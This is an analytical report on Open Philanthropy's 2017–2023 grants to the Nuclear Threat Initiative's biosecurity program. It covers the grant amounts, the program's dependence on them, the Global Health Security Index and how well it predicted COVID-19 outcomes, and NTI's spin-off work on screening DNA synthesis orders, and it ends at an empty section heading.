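# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity program, 2018–2025

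## The grants, the reasons given for them, and their weight in NTI's budget

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a US grantmaker. Most of the money for the grants it recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. One of Open Philanthropy's fields is biosecurity, which aims to prevent, detect and contain dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Its published grants from 2017 to 2023 include eight, totaling about $29.5 million, to the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington.

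Sam Nunn, a former US senator, and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded NTI in January 2001 to reduce the dangers from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In NTI's *2021 Annual Report*, its longtime president, Joan Rohlfing, described its method as developing an idea, promoting it internationally, testing it in the field, and scaling it up if it works. NTI had a biological program from the start, headed by Margaret Hamburg, who later ran the US Food and Drug Administration. Open Philanthropy therefore paid to enlarge an existing program, now called Global Biological Policy and Programs (NTI | bio), that had long been less prominent than NTI's nuclear work.

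The grants repeatedly refer to "global catastrophic biological risk", the risk of a biological event that, in NTI's description, could undermine humanity's long-term future through enormous loss of life, social instability and prolonged harm to governments and economies. COVID-19 falls well short of that. In *Nuclear Threat Initiative's Global Biological Policy and Programs*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, calls it relatively mild compared with the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Much of the worry about something worse concerns engineered pathogens, since the price of made-to-order DNA has fallen by many orders of magnitude. The distinction matters for judging the grants because a program can do useful work on ordinary epidemics while doing little about the extreme cases.

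### The published grants

Most of the sums below come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages. The most detailed is *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, on the October 2017 award. The November 2018 figure comes from Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative*.

| Date | Sum | Term | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | $476,859 | Not stated | First phase of a Global Health Security Index, a public scoring of countries' readiness for epidemics | Open Philanthropy |
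| October 2017 | $6,000,000 | 3 years | Support for the biosecurity program | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2018 | $3,556,773 | 2 years | Creating the index | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2018 | $1,904,942 | 3 years | Projects on global catastrophic biological risks | Good Ventures |
| February 2020 | $8,000,000 | 3 years | Support for the biosecurity program | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2020 | $500,000 | Not stated | COVID-19 work | Open Philanthropy |
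| December 2021 | $1,250,000 | 2 years | Work on global catastrophic biological risks | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | $7,831,500 | 3 years | Support for the biosecurity program | Open Philanthropy |
| **Total** | **$29,520,074** | | | |

Of the total, $23,043,215 dates from 2018 or later. The February 2020 grant is uncertain by about a million dollars because Good Ventures lists a different amount, $7,000,045. Both funders say the amount changed in August 2020 and again in January 2021, but neither explains the gap. Good Ventures may count only its own share, which would fit with the donor list in NTI's *2022 Annual Report*, where Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy appear separately. With the lower figure, the total is $28,520,119.

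Three grants of program support, in October 2017, February 2020 and 2023, make up 74 percent of the money. Program support goes to the whole division, and NTI decides how to allocate it among projects. Only the two index grants, which total $4,033,632, pay for a single named product. None of the eight stated purposes mentions the program's two best-known later ventures, IBBIS, a Geneva organization that works on screening DNA orders, and the AIxBio Global Forum, which deals with artificial intelligence in biology. The closest is the purpose of the 2023 grant, which includes efforts to "safeguard gene synthesis globally" as well as strengthening the international regime against biological weapons and building up the field. Open Philanthropy's money may well have helped to build both ventures, but the grant descriptions don't show how much went to each.

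The stated purposes of the smaller grants are only slightly more specific. Good Ventures said the November 2018 grant was for international dialogues on threats from states and work to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1975 treaty that bans such weapons. The December 2021 grant covered advocacy with governments, advocacy against developing biological weapons, and methods for detecting and limiting catastrophic events. The COVID-19 grant gave NTI the most discretion. Open Philanthropy wrote that the work "may include" COVID Local, an online tool for local decision-makers, help and advocacy for low-income countries, or other activities. This grant came three months after the $8 million award and raised NTI's support for 2020 by only a small fraction, so the pandemic did not redirect the funding much.

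Open Philanthropy's $6 million grant to NTI in October 2017 was well under half the size of its grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that January. The Johns Hopkins grant, $16 million over three years, was Open Philanthropy's largest in biosecurity up to then (Open Philanthropy 2017). The center was also NTI's partner on the index, so Open Philanthropy was funding both organizations while they built it.

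NTI has continued to list the funder among its donors since the 2023 award. *What does it take to build a safer world?* (2025), NTI's report on 2024, lists it as Open Philanthropy, and *Meeting the Moment* (2026), NTI's report on 2025, lists it as Coefficient Giving. The donor lists don't give amounts. A three-year grant made in 2023 would still have been running in both years, so the listings are not evidence of a newer grant.

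### The case for program support in October 2017

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave its fullest reasons for supporting the program as a whole. Its grants of $8 million in 2020 and $7.8 million in 2023 make up nearly three-quarters of the money, but it published little more about them than their purpose and length. The 2017 reasons are therefore the main explanation available for those grants.

The budget allotted about $2.1 million to staff time, about $2.65 million to direct project costs, and about $500,000 to overhead. The remaining $750,000 was flexible, for ideas that came up during the three years. Open Philanthropy expected the money to support biosecurity work in China, international norms for dual-use research (research that could be used for harm as well as good), and new ideas in biosurveillance (monitoring populations for signs of an outbreak). It also thought NTI was unlikely to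 find much general support for the program elsewhere, although other funders would probably pay for particular projects.

The first reason Open Philanthropy gave was NTI's record of wins in nuclear security and arms control. It also credited NTI with an advantage in working with foreign governments on difficult security questions. It is reasonable to infer that an organization able to bring Russian and American officials together could do something similar in biology, but this is uncertain because biology has no short list of facilities to guard, and much of the relevant capability is in companies and universities.

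Another reason was confidence in Elizabeth Cameron, who had joined NTI in March 2017 to lead the program after a senior White House post handling biodefense and global health security for the National Security Council. Cameron had been in the job for seven months when Open Philanthropy made the grant, so that confidence must have rested mostly on work done before NTI. Cameron was still vice president when Founders Pledge prepared its recommendation in the autumn of 2020, at about the end of the grant's three years. By the end of 2021, Hamburg was interim vice president.

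Open Philanthropy hedged most on the reason closest to its own priorities, which was that NTI appeared "open to considering" work on preventing global catastrophes. It did not expect NTI to share its degree of focus on them, and forecast a "moderate level of engagement" during the grant. Open Philanthropy was prepared to fund a good deal of ordinary biosecurity work to get some work on the extreme risks.

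The forecast appears to have been too low. Thirteen months later, Open Philanthropy made a separate grant for catastrophic risks alone, and NTI's 2021 annual report has a separate heading for "Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks." But this is weak evidence that NTI changed its mind, because Open Philanthropy was paying for the new emphasis and the person NTI hired to carry it out came from Open Philanthropy.

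Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that NTI, which had ambitious plans and needed to hire, might be slow to recruit or to finish projects. Open Philanthropy set no numerical target and did not say what result would count as failure. It investigated the grant by meeting several times with Cameron and Deborah Rosenblum, NTI's executive vice president, and by reviewing the budget and the project concept notes. NTI staff read the account of the grant before it was published, so it was unlikely to include harsh doubts even if Open Philanthropy had them.

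### The program officer who moved to NTI

At Open Philanthropy, a grant investigator is the staff member who examines a proposal and makes the case for it. Jaime Yassif, then the program officer for biosecurity, filled this role for the October 2017 grant and again for the July 2018 grant to create the index. The two grants total $9,556,773.

The $1.9 million grant for catastrophic risks followed in November 2018. In announcing it, NTI also welcomed Yassif, who would join as a senior fellow "to implement new projects funded by this grant". NTI did not say whether the grant also paid Yassif's salary, though staff time had taken more than a third of the 2017 budget. Yassif's last listed investigation of an NTI grant came four months before this award. NTI did not say in the announcement when it and Yassif began discussing the job, and Good Ventures' entry for the grant does not name its investigator.

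Yassif started in 2019. NTI later put Yassif, a former program officer, in charge of the whole division, announcing the promotion in *Jaime Yassif, Ph.D., Named Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs*. According to NTI's staff lists, the promotion came between the end of 2021, when Yassif was still a senior fellow, and the end of 2023. Yassif was vice president until the end of 2025 and then advised the team as a consultant, according to NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*. NTI announced Jake Jordan as the successor. Jordan had worked at NTI from 2018 to 2020 and had launched the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative, from which IBBIS emerged.

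*Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), a professional biography that also covers Yassif's later job at NTI, states that Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. It lists establishing the index among the work those grants supported. The two NTI grants credited to Yassif account for just under a quarter of that sum. Open Philanthropy awarded NTI a further $17.6 million from 2020 onward, after Yassif had moved to NTI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie investigated the $8 million grant, and he and Jacob Trefethen investigated the COVID-19 grant together.

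### How much of the program the grants paid for

NTI reports how much it spends on each division but not how much each donor gives to each division, so any figure for dependence on Open Philanthropy is an estimate. For the estimate below, each grant is spread evenly over the months from its award to the end of its term. Ranges reflect the two different amounts published for the February 2020 grant.

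| Year | Program spending | Share of all NTI spending | Open Philanthropy money, spread evenly | Estimated share of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6,316,856 | 26% | $4.41 million | 70% |
| 2021 | $5,987,483 | 28% | $2.91–3.25 million | 49–54% |
| 2022 | $4,803,453 | 25% | $2.96–3.29 million | 62–69% |
| 2023 | $4,436,050 | 23% | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2024 | $8,493,826 | 33% | $2.61 million | 31% |
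| 2025 | $4,848,646 | 21% | $2.61 million | 54% |

The spending figures for the first and fourth of these years come from NTI's *2019 Annual Report* and *Securing the Future* (2024), and the rest come from the yearly reports already named. Any estimate for 2023 depends too heavily on the month in which the newest grant began. The estimates for 2024 and 2025 don't depend on the month, because a three-year grant that began at any point in 2023 covers both years in full.

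The assumption that the grants were spent evenly is a strong one. Open Philanthropy expected that hiring might run late, which would push spending from the early years into later ones. Overhead also lowers the shares slightly, because NTI reports management costs on a separate line and part of each grant probably isn't counted as program spending. If overhead took a twelfth of the 2023 grant, as it did in 2017, the share for 2025 would drop from 54 to 49 percent. The table also leaves out the COVID-19 grant, which has no stated term. None of this much changes the broad picture, in which Open Philanthropy covered roughly half of the program or more in every year with an estimate except 2024.

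By the same method, the grants amounted to a far smaller share of NTI's total spending: 18 percent in 2019, 10 percent in 2024 and 11 percent in 2025. Losing them would seriously hurt NTI, but it would hurt NTI | bio much more. The 2023 award runs out in 2026, and unless another grant replaces it, the program will have to raise the equivalent of about half of its 2025 spending from other sources.

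Program spending nearly doubled in 2024, then fell by $3.6 million, or 43 percent, in 2025, to slightly above its 2022 level. A one-off transfer to IBBIS, which NTI launched in early 2024 and made independent, could explain the temporary increase. But NTI's report on the year does not give a sum for such a transfer, and the division had other new work in 2024, including the first meetings of the AIxBio Global Forum. The explanation could be checked against NTI's published annual tax forms, on which US nonprofits have to report sizable grants to other organizations. If IBBIS did receive several million dollars, the 31 percent for 2024 understates how far NTI's continuing work relied on Open Philanthropy.

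Other donors supported the program, mostly with smaller sums or for particular projects, as Open Philanthropy had predicted. The Robertson Foundation helped pay to start the index. The Gates Foundation's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2017) records $250,000 over 20 months for the same purpose, about a fourteenth of what Open Philanthropy contributed the following July. In its letter to supporters for 2023, NTI also thanks the Carnegie Corporation, the MacArthur Foundation, Effective Giving and Founders Pledge, but does not separate money for biology from money for nuclear work.

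Founders Pledge recommended NTI | bio to its donors as one of the highest-impact biosecurity organizations in the world, but it based that recommendation largely on Open Philanthropy's judgment. It called Open Philanthropy its research partner, relied on background research by current and former Open Philanthropy staff, and quoted the 2017 grant page on NTI's effectiveness in its notes. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge itself. Donors who followed the recommendation still added new money to the program.

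## The Global Health Security Index: how it scores countries and whether the scores predict anything

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index covers 195 countries and is the only NTI product with its own Open Philanthropy grants. When Open Philanthropy funded the planning phase in February 2017, the World Health Organization (WHO) already had a similar tool, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), launched in 2016. The JEE is voluntary, and countries help carry out their own assessments. In *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Planning Grant for Global Health Security Index* (2017), Open Philanthropy objected that a country could get a high JEE score while being, in its view, unprepared for a pandemic. It left the planning phase to determine whether an index could measure capacity better than the JEE and whether countries published enough data to support one.

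Open Philanthropy hoped that public scores would put political pressure on governments that neglected health security, and would show funders where the gaps were. The model was NTI's Nuclear Security Index, which Open Philanthropy understood to have influenced government decisions. The GHS Index team later credited the nuclear index with encouraging ten countries to remove or dispose of their highly enriched uranium between 2012 and 2016. World leaders were also holding summits on nuclear security in those years, so the index's effect is hard to isolate.

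NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security built the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business owned by the publisher of *The Economist*. The unit later worked on the index under the names Economist Impact and Economist Enterprise. Experts from 12 countries helped design the framework, and the team tested it on four countries. Open Philanthropy then funded the full index in July 2018. It didn't publish what the trial had shown about either question, though its decision to go ahead suggests it was satisfied. NTI's *Global Health Security Index* (2019) says the first edition would not have been possible without Open Philanthropy, the Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation.

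### How a country gets its score

The current method dates from the second edition, and Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) describes it in full. Researchers answer 171 questions about each country using laws, government websites, academic papers, news reports and existing databases. Most of the qualitative questions are yes-or-no, but some allow partial credit. For example, a country gets 3 points if it requires drug tests, background checks and psychological assessments for people with access to dangerous biological materials, and 1 point if it requires only one of these.

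The researchers next convert each answer to a scale from 0 to 100:

normalized score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values for that question. A country with 3 points on a 0–4 scale for the risk of social unrest gets 75. Weighted averages then combine the 171 answers into 96 subindicators, the subindicators into 37 indicators, and the indicators into six categories. By default, each category counts for one-sixth of the overall score, and the indicators within a category count equally.

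The United States ranked first in 2021. Its category scores, from the GHS Index's *United States of America* (2021), are below. A higher score for risk environment means lower risk.

| Category | Indicators | US score | World average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 6 | 79.4 | 28.4 |
| Detection and reporting | 6 | 80.1 | 32.3 |
| Rapid response | 7 | 65.7 | 37.6 |
| Health system | 7 | 75.2 | 31.5 |
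| Compliance with international norms | 6 | 81.9 | 47.8 |
| Risk environment | 5 | 73.3 | 55.8 |
| **Overall** | **37** | **75.9** | **38.9** |

The six US scores add up to 455.6, and a sixth of that is 75.9.

These weights give little emphasis to Open Philanthropy's main concern, engineered or deliberately released pathogens. The most relevant indicators are biosecurity, biosafety and dual-use research. Each is one of six in its category and makes up 2.8 percent of the total, so a country could score zero on all three and still get almost 92 overall. Environmental risks, which include urbanization and natural disasters, count slightly more than biosecurity because their category has only five indicators.

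The biosecurity, biosafety and dual-use research indicators are therefore more useful than the ranking for assessing catastrophic risk. Their world averages in 2021 were 18.7 for biosecurity, 20.9 for biosafety and 2.6 for dual-use research, which includes whether a country requires sellers of made-to-order DNA to screen their orders. NTI still uses the finding that 178 countries scored below 50 on biosecurity.

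### The editions so far

NTI and its partners released the first edition on October 24, 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world. It had 140 questions, and the average score was 40.2, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). The United States scored highest, at 83.5, and the United Kingdom came second. An international panel of experts chose the weights. Within prevention, for instance, immunization counted for 19.5 percent and dual-use research for 14.4 percent, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*.

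The team added 31 questions for the 2021 edition. The new and revised questions covered contact tracing, plans for measures such as distancing, scaling up testing, and whether senior leaders had spread misinformation about infectious diseases. Countries with a plan only for COVID-19 or influenza now got half credit on several questions. The team also dropped the expert weights, because the pandemic was changing experts' views of what mattered. Health systems and risk environment had lower weights in 2019, but both turned out to matter a great deal.

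In 2021 the world average fell to 38.9 and the US score to 75.9, although countries had hardly changed. When the team applied the new method to the 2019 data, the world average was 0.1 points lower than in 2021 and the US score was about 76, so nearly all of the 7.6-point fall in the US score came from the method. The new weights explain little of this, since an equal average of the original 2019 category scores gives 83.1. Most of it came from the new questions, which lowered the US detection score for 2019 from 98.2 to 75.3. Because a reasonable revision can move one country's category score by 23 points, small gaps between countries in the ranking can't mean very much.

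Research for the second edition began in August 2020, about when the July 2018 grant ran out, so that grant probably paid for the first edition. Open Philanthropy's general program support may have helped fund the second.

No global edition has followed. An expert panel revised the questions in March 2023, but the next release, in July 2026, was an Africa Health Security Index covering 54 countries with 190 questions. The Gates Foundation funded it, and NTI led it with Economist Enterprise, Brown University's Pandemic Center and the Science for Africa Foundation. The GHS Index's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026) reports an average score of 41.5, up from 31.0 in 2019 and 32.4 in 2021. Biosecurity averaged only 14.9 and dual-use research 1.9.

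The 41.5 isn't comparable with the global 38.9, because the team rescaled the African scores against the 54 countries alone. The team also had to score earlier years on newly written questions. The GHS Index's *Methodology* explains that for four of these, the team assumed that a country without a capacity in 2026 had also lacked it earlier. Scores on those four questions therefore couldn't fall, but four questions out of 190 can't account for a rise of nine points. Some of the rise may come from better publication of laws and plans, since researchers give credit only for what they can find in public.

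### Scores and COVID-19 deaths

The United States had the top score in 2019, but by 2020 it had reported more confirmed COVID-19 cases than any other country. NTI responded that the top rank had never meant the country was adequately prepared, and that capacity isn't enough if leaders don't use it. The US profile did contain a warning that the ranking alone didn't show. The country scored 25.3 for access to healthcare, compared with a world average of 38.4.

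In early comparisons across many countries, higher index scores did not go with better COVID-19 outcomes. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider et al., 2020) compared both scores with how quickly countries detected their first case and with reported deaths per million up to March 11 and July 1, 2020. Neither the index nor the JEE was a good predictor. The correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Countries with higher scores therefore tended to report more deaths, the opposite of what would be expected if the scores measured preparedness well, though the relationship was weak. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* reports that other researchers also found worse outcomes in higher-scoring countries among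 the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor test of the index. It rewards countries for testing widely and certifying causes of death, which also lead them to count more of their COVID-19 deaths. Rich countries also have older populations, and age was the most important risk factor for dying of the disease. The results also depend on when deaths are counted. In the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation between scores and death rates of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

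Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both undercounting and age in 183 countries. They started from excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, as estimated for 2020 and 2021 by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at US rates for their age:

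mortality ratio = excess deaths / sum over ages of (US COVID-19 death rate × country's population at that age)

A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as US rates would imply. The correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before the age adjustment, which is indistinguishable from zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to do better. After accounting for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The United States remained an outlier, with the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

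This is the best evidence for the index, but I would not call it strong, and the reasons are worth spelling out.

The relationship disappeared when the researchers used excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead of IHME's. They noted that those estimates rely more heavily on reported deaths, which is a fair reason to prefer IHME's, but the result still wasn't replicated with the other estimates. They also made 57 comparisons and lowered their threshold for statistical significance to 0.0009 to compensate. With income included, the p-value for the overall score was 0.0015, just above that threshold. The researchers were not disinterested, since they included staff of NTI and the Gates Foundation, as well as Jennifer Nuzzo, who had helped lead the index at Johns Hopkins.

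A later paper, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma and colleagues, 2024), shows the effect of each correction separately, using death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case. For every 10 percent increase in the index, reported death rates were 3 percent higher. After correcting for missing deaths, the rates were 7 percent lower, and after also correcting for age, they were 10 percent lower. Only the last figure comes close to statistical significance, with a range from 19.5 percent lower to no difference.

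Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that age adjustment barely changed the ranking of a selection of countries with detailed mortality records, with a rank correlation above 0.95 between the crude and adjusted figures. This is consistent with Ledesma and colleagues' results if the adjustment matters mainly for poorer countries with young populations. Those countries also have the least reliable death counts, so the favorable result for the index depends most on the weakest data.

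In the 2023 study, the risk environment category had a correlation of −0.59 with the mortality ratio, much stronger than that of the whole index. Government effectiveness, one subindicator in that category, had a correlation of −0.60, so a single rating of how well a government works tracked deaths better than all 171 questions combined. Some of the things that preparedness programs usually pay for correlated only weakly with the ratio, including the epidemiology workforce (−0.11), exercises of response plans (−0.12) and emergency response operations (−0.03).

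Researchers in New Zealand reached a similar conclusion after adjusting for income and corruption. In a briefing for PHCC, a public health communication center there, they reported that the index was a valid predictor of pandemic outcomes outside island jurisdictions and that risk environment was its strongest category. Their models explained economic performance poorly.

Higher-scoring countries probably lost fewer people in the COVID-19 pandemic than their age structure would imply, but much of that seems to come from good government in general. The pandemic also provides almost no evidence on whether the biosecurity and dual-use indicators are valid, because stopping a deliberate attack or a laboratory accident is a different task from coping with a virus that is already spreading.

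### Was it better than the Joint External Evaluation?

Open Philanthropy's first question was whether the index measures capacity better than the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), and there is little evidence that it does. Haider and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between index and JEE scores, so each accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other. In the 2024 study, the JEE's overall score had nearly the same relationship with adjusted death rates as the index did. Open Philanthropy's complaint that unprepared countries could get high JEE scores also applies to the US result on the index.

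The index has other advantages. It covers every country, including those that never volunteered for a JEE, and governments don't take part in the scoring. It also includes the risk environment, which the JEE leaves out and which had the strongest relationship with COVID-19 deaths. But a health ministry can do little about most of what that category measures, so the category is more useful for judging vulnerability than for deciding what to fix.

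Researchers found enough public information to score 195 countries in both editions of the index, but they couldn't measure some things, such as how long a government takes to respond after identifying an outbreak. They invited every government to check its preliminary results, and 16 replied for the first edition and 19 for the second.

### Objections to the indicators, and the team's replies

Razavi, Erondu and Okereke made the most detailed early critique of the index in *The Global Health Security Index* (2020). They worked on a Public Health England project to help countries comply with the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on cross-border health threats that also underlie the JEE. They argued that the index favors the priorities of rich countries. A poor country with a heavy burden of endemic disease may be right to spend little on biosafety, but it loses points for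 doing so.

The index team replied that scores correlated only weakly with income per person, at 0.45, and that Thailand, Georgia and Nigeria were among the top five for access to healthcare. Its strongest point was that poor countries would suffer most from an accidental or deliberate release. A correlation of 0.45 isn't especially weak, and Ledesma and colleagues' regional averages for 2021 ranged from 32.9 in sub-Saharan Africa to 65.8 in high-income countries. But a link with income doesn't by itself prove bias, since laboratories and hospitals cost money.

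The reliance on public sources is a more serious problem. Razavi and colleagues noted that a capable country can score badly because its documents aren't available. The index team defended the rule as an incentive for transparency, and said that when 16 governments checked their results, only minimal changes followed. Those checks are weak evidence about the other 179 countries, and the team conceded that gaps in public data hurt poorer countries' scores disproportionately. The rule is especially awkward for biosecurity, because some governments have good reason to keep their biosecurity regulations secret.

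Razavi and colleagues also objected that some indicators could score only 0, 50 or 100 while others could take almost any value in between, and that the expert weights were a matter of opinion. The index team said that yes-or-no questions left less room for researchers' own judgment and that users could change the weights themselves. In 2021 it dropped the expert weights as the default. It kept urbanization as a subindicator, although Razavi and colleagues had objected that a country loses points for having large cities however well it manages them. The team generally defended such measures by saying that outbreaks have causes well outside the health sector.

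Razavi and colleagues advised against comparing countries by score and suggested following each country's own progress over time instead. The index team replied that rankings attract press coverage and so put pressure on decision-makers, which is what Open Philanthropy had hoped the grant would do. But a high ranking can also reassure people, and in 2020 NTI had to explain publicly why first place did not mean that the United States was ready.

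### Use by governments and funders

In *NTI to Launch Global Health Security Index with New Grant*, NTI named governments, development banks and donors as the index's intended users. A few uses are documented. Malaysia's science ministry and its partners built a COVID-19 recovery index in which measures including the GHS Index's prevention category made up 30 percent of the weight. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry includes the 2019 report in its evidence. In October 2026, African ambassadors and US officials met at NTI to discuss how the Africa edition could guide spending, according to NTI's *Africa Health Security Index*.

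None of these examples involves a government changing a law or budget because of its score. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts to finance preparedness in poorer countries, would be an obvious user of the scores. Elizabeth Cameron, who had led the index at NTI and now advises Brown's Pandemic Center, mentioned the fund at the launch of the Africa edition as one of the efforts linked to the index. She did not say that the fund uses the scores to award money.

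Changes in the scores are also poor evidence of political pressure. The world average barely moved between 2019 and 2021. Africa's rose by nine points over the next five years, but *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026), from Brown's Pandemic Center, attributes the rise to investments that African governments and their partners made after COVID-19. Africa's average fell from 52.5 to 50.5 on national commitments to finance health security, the measure closest to what Open Philanthropy wanted to influence. Eighteen countries no longer showed evidence of active commitments, while seven others began to.

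## From the risk reduction initiative to IBBIS: screening DNA orders and setting conditions on research funding

To explain why it set up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), NTI cited the index's finding that 94 percent of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research. IBBIS grew out of the Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative (BIRRI) and focused first on the sale of made-to-order DNA. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Vaccine developers and many other researchers depend on this service, but a malicious or careless customer could order DNA from a dangerous pathogen.

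According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), an industry group called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium began working on screening DNA orders in 2009. The US health department recommended screening in 2010 and strengthened its advice in 2023, but following it was voluntary. In its report on 2021, NTI wrote that no country legally required companies to screen DNA orders and customers, so a company could legally skip the checks and save money.

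### What the law requires now

The US government has used its research budget to promote screening. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the first version, from April 2024, which made buying from suppliers that follow screening rules a condition of federal life-science funding. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, which was 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

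Under the new policy, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory), from approved suppliers. Suppliers will have to check their customers' identities, keep records for at least eight years, and submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

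It doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal research money. In Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

Congress could extend the rules to everyone. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations. NTI endorsed the Senate bill, and the House has a separate one. Neither has become law, and NTI is now aiming for a combined bill early in the next Congress.

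The European Union is also still at the proposal stage. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which would require screening and reporting for "biotechnology products of concern", according to a summary by BILL, a legislative alert service. The proposal's text, published by the Council of the EU, describes existing national screening rules as "divergent or absent". The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the act, according to the Parliament's *European Biotech Act*. National health ministers held their first debate on it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

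In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) discusses parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and argues that US rules could spread screening without a treaty because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply. The legal gap that NTI described in 2021 is narrower, but a US company that sells only to private customers can still decline to screen.

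### From expert meetings to a foundation in Geneva

By the end of 2021, NTI had convened experts online to discuss the mission of a proposed global organization. R. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, spent six months at NTI | bio and led the first study of what the organization should do. A steering group from universities, industry, philanthropy and international bodies advised on the plan. NTI was also developing free screening software with the World Economic Forum.

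NTI planned to launch both IBBIS and the software in 2022. NTI's *A Year of Unprecedented Urgency* (2023) gave 2023 as the expected launch date. The launch took place on February 15, 2024, alongside the Munich Security Conference (NTI, 2024). NTI chose Piers Millett, who had worked at the synthetic-biology competition iGEM and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as founding executive director of IBBIS. IBBIS is now a Swiss foundation. Its advisory group at launch had 13 members from 12 countries, including China, India and Pakistan.

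The launch was more than 13 months late, even counting from the last day of 2022. The software may have been later still. NTI described it as available at the Munich launch, but Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis* (2023) dates its release as a free, open-source package to May 2024. NTI's *2024 Impact Report* gives the development time as five years.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 worry about slow projects proved justified here. The delay probably did limited harm in the United States, because few companies had a legal or financial reason to adopt the software until the first federal funding condition appeared, only weeks before the May release. The delay is harder to excuse in countries with no rules, where a free tool was supposed to help sellers most.

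### How the software checks an order

The software is called the Common Mechanism, or commec. Wheeler (2024), in *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening*, presents it as a baseline that could make screening practical for more companies around the world. The input is the ordered sequence in a standard text format. *Common Mechanism Databases*, part of the public documentation, lists four steps:

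1. Compare the sequence with a special database of biological risks.
2. Compare the proteins it could encode with a large public database, looking for matches to regulated organisms.
3. Do the same for the DNA or RNA sequence itself.
4. Check a database of harmless sequences for an innocent explanation of any match.

A flagged order resembles something of concern, but the customer may have a good reason for placing it, such as vaccine or diagnostics research. Company staff must find out who the customer is and whether the order makes sense, then decide whether to fill it. IBBIS publishes guidance for these customer checks, but the company runs commec on its own computers and makes the decision itself. Under the new US policy, verified screeners will also report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve.

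IBBIS's *Testing v0.1 of the Common Mechanism* reports that the early software was sensitive to sequences of concern without raising unnecessary alarms. In July 2026, IBBIS released version 2.0, which screens a hundred times faster and has a database download a hundred times smaller. In a 2026 fundraising appeal, IBBIS says the tool has a false-positive rate below 2 percent for engineered sequences and catches more than 97 percent of AI-redesigned proteins.

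A rate of 2 percent would mean 20 unnecessary reviews for every 1,000 harmless engineered sequences. Because dangerous orders are presumably very rare, almost every flag will concern a legitimate customer. The software is free, but companies have to pay staff to review the flags, which could matter a lot to a small company. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) found four recently updated tools effective, though two needed further upgrades, and urged work on other approaches as AI advances.

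### How many companies use it

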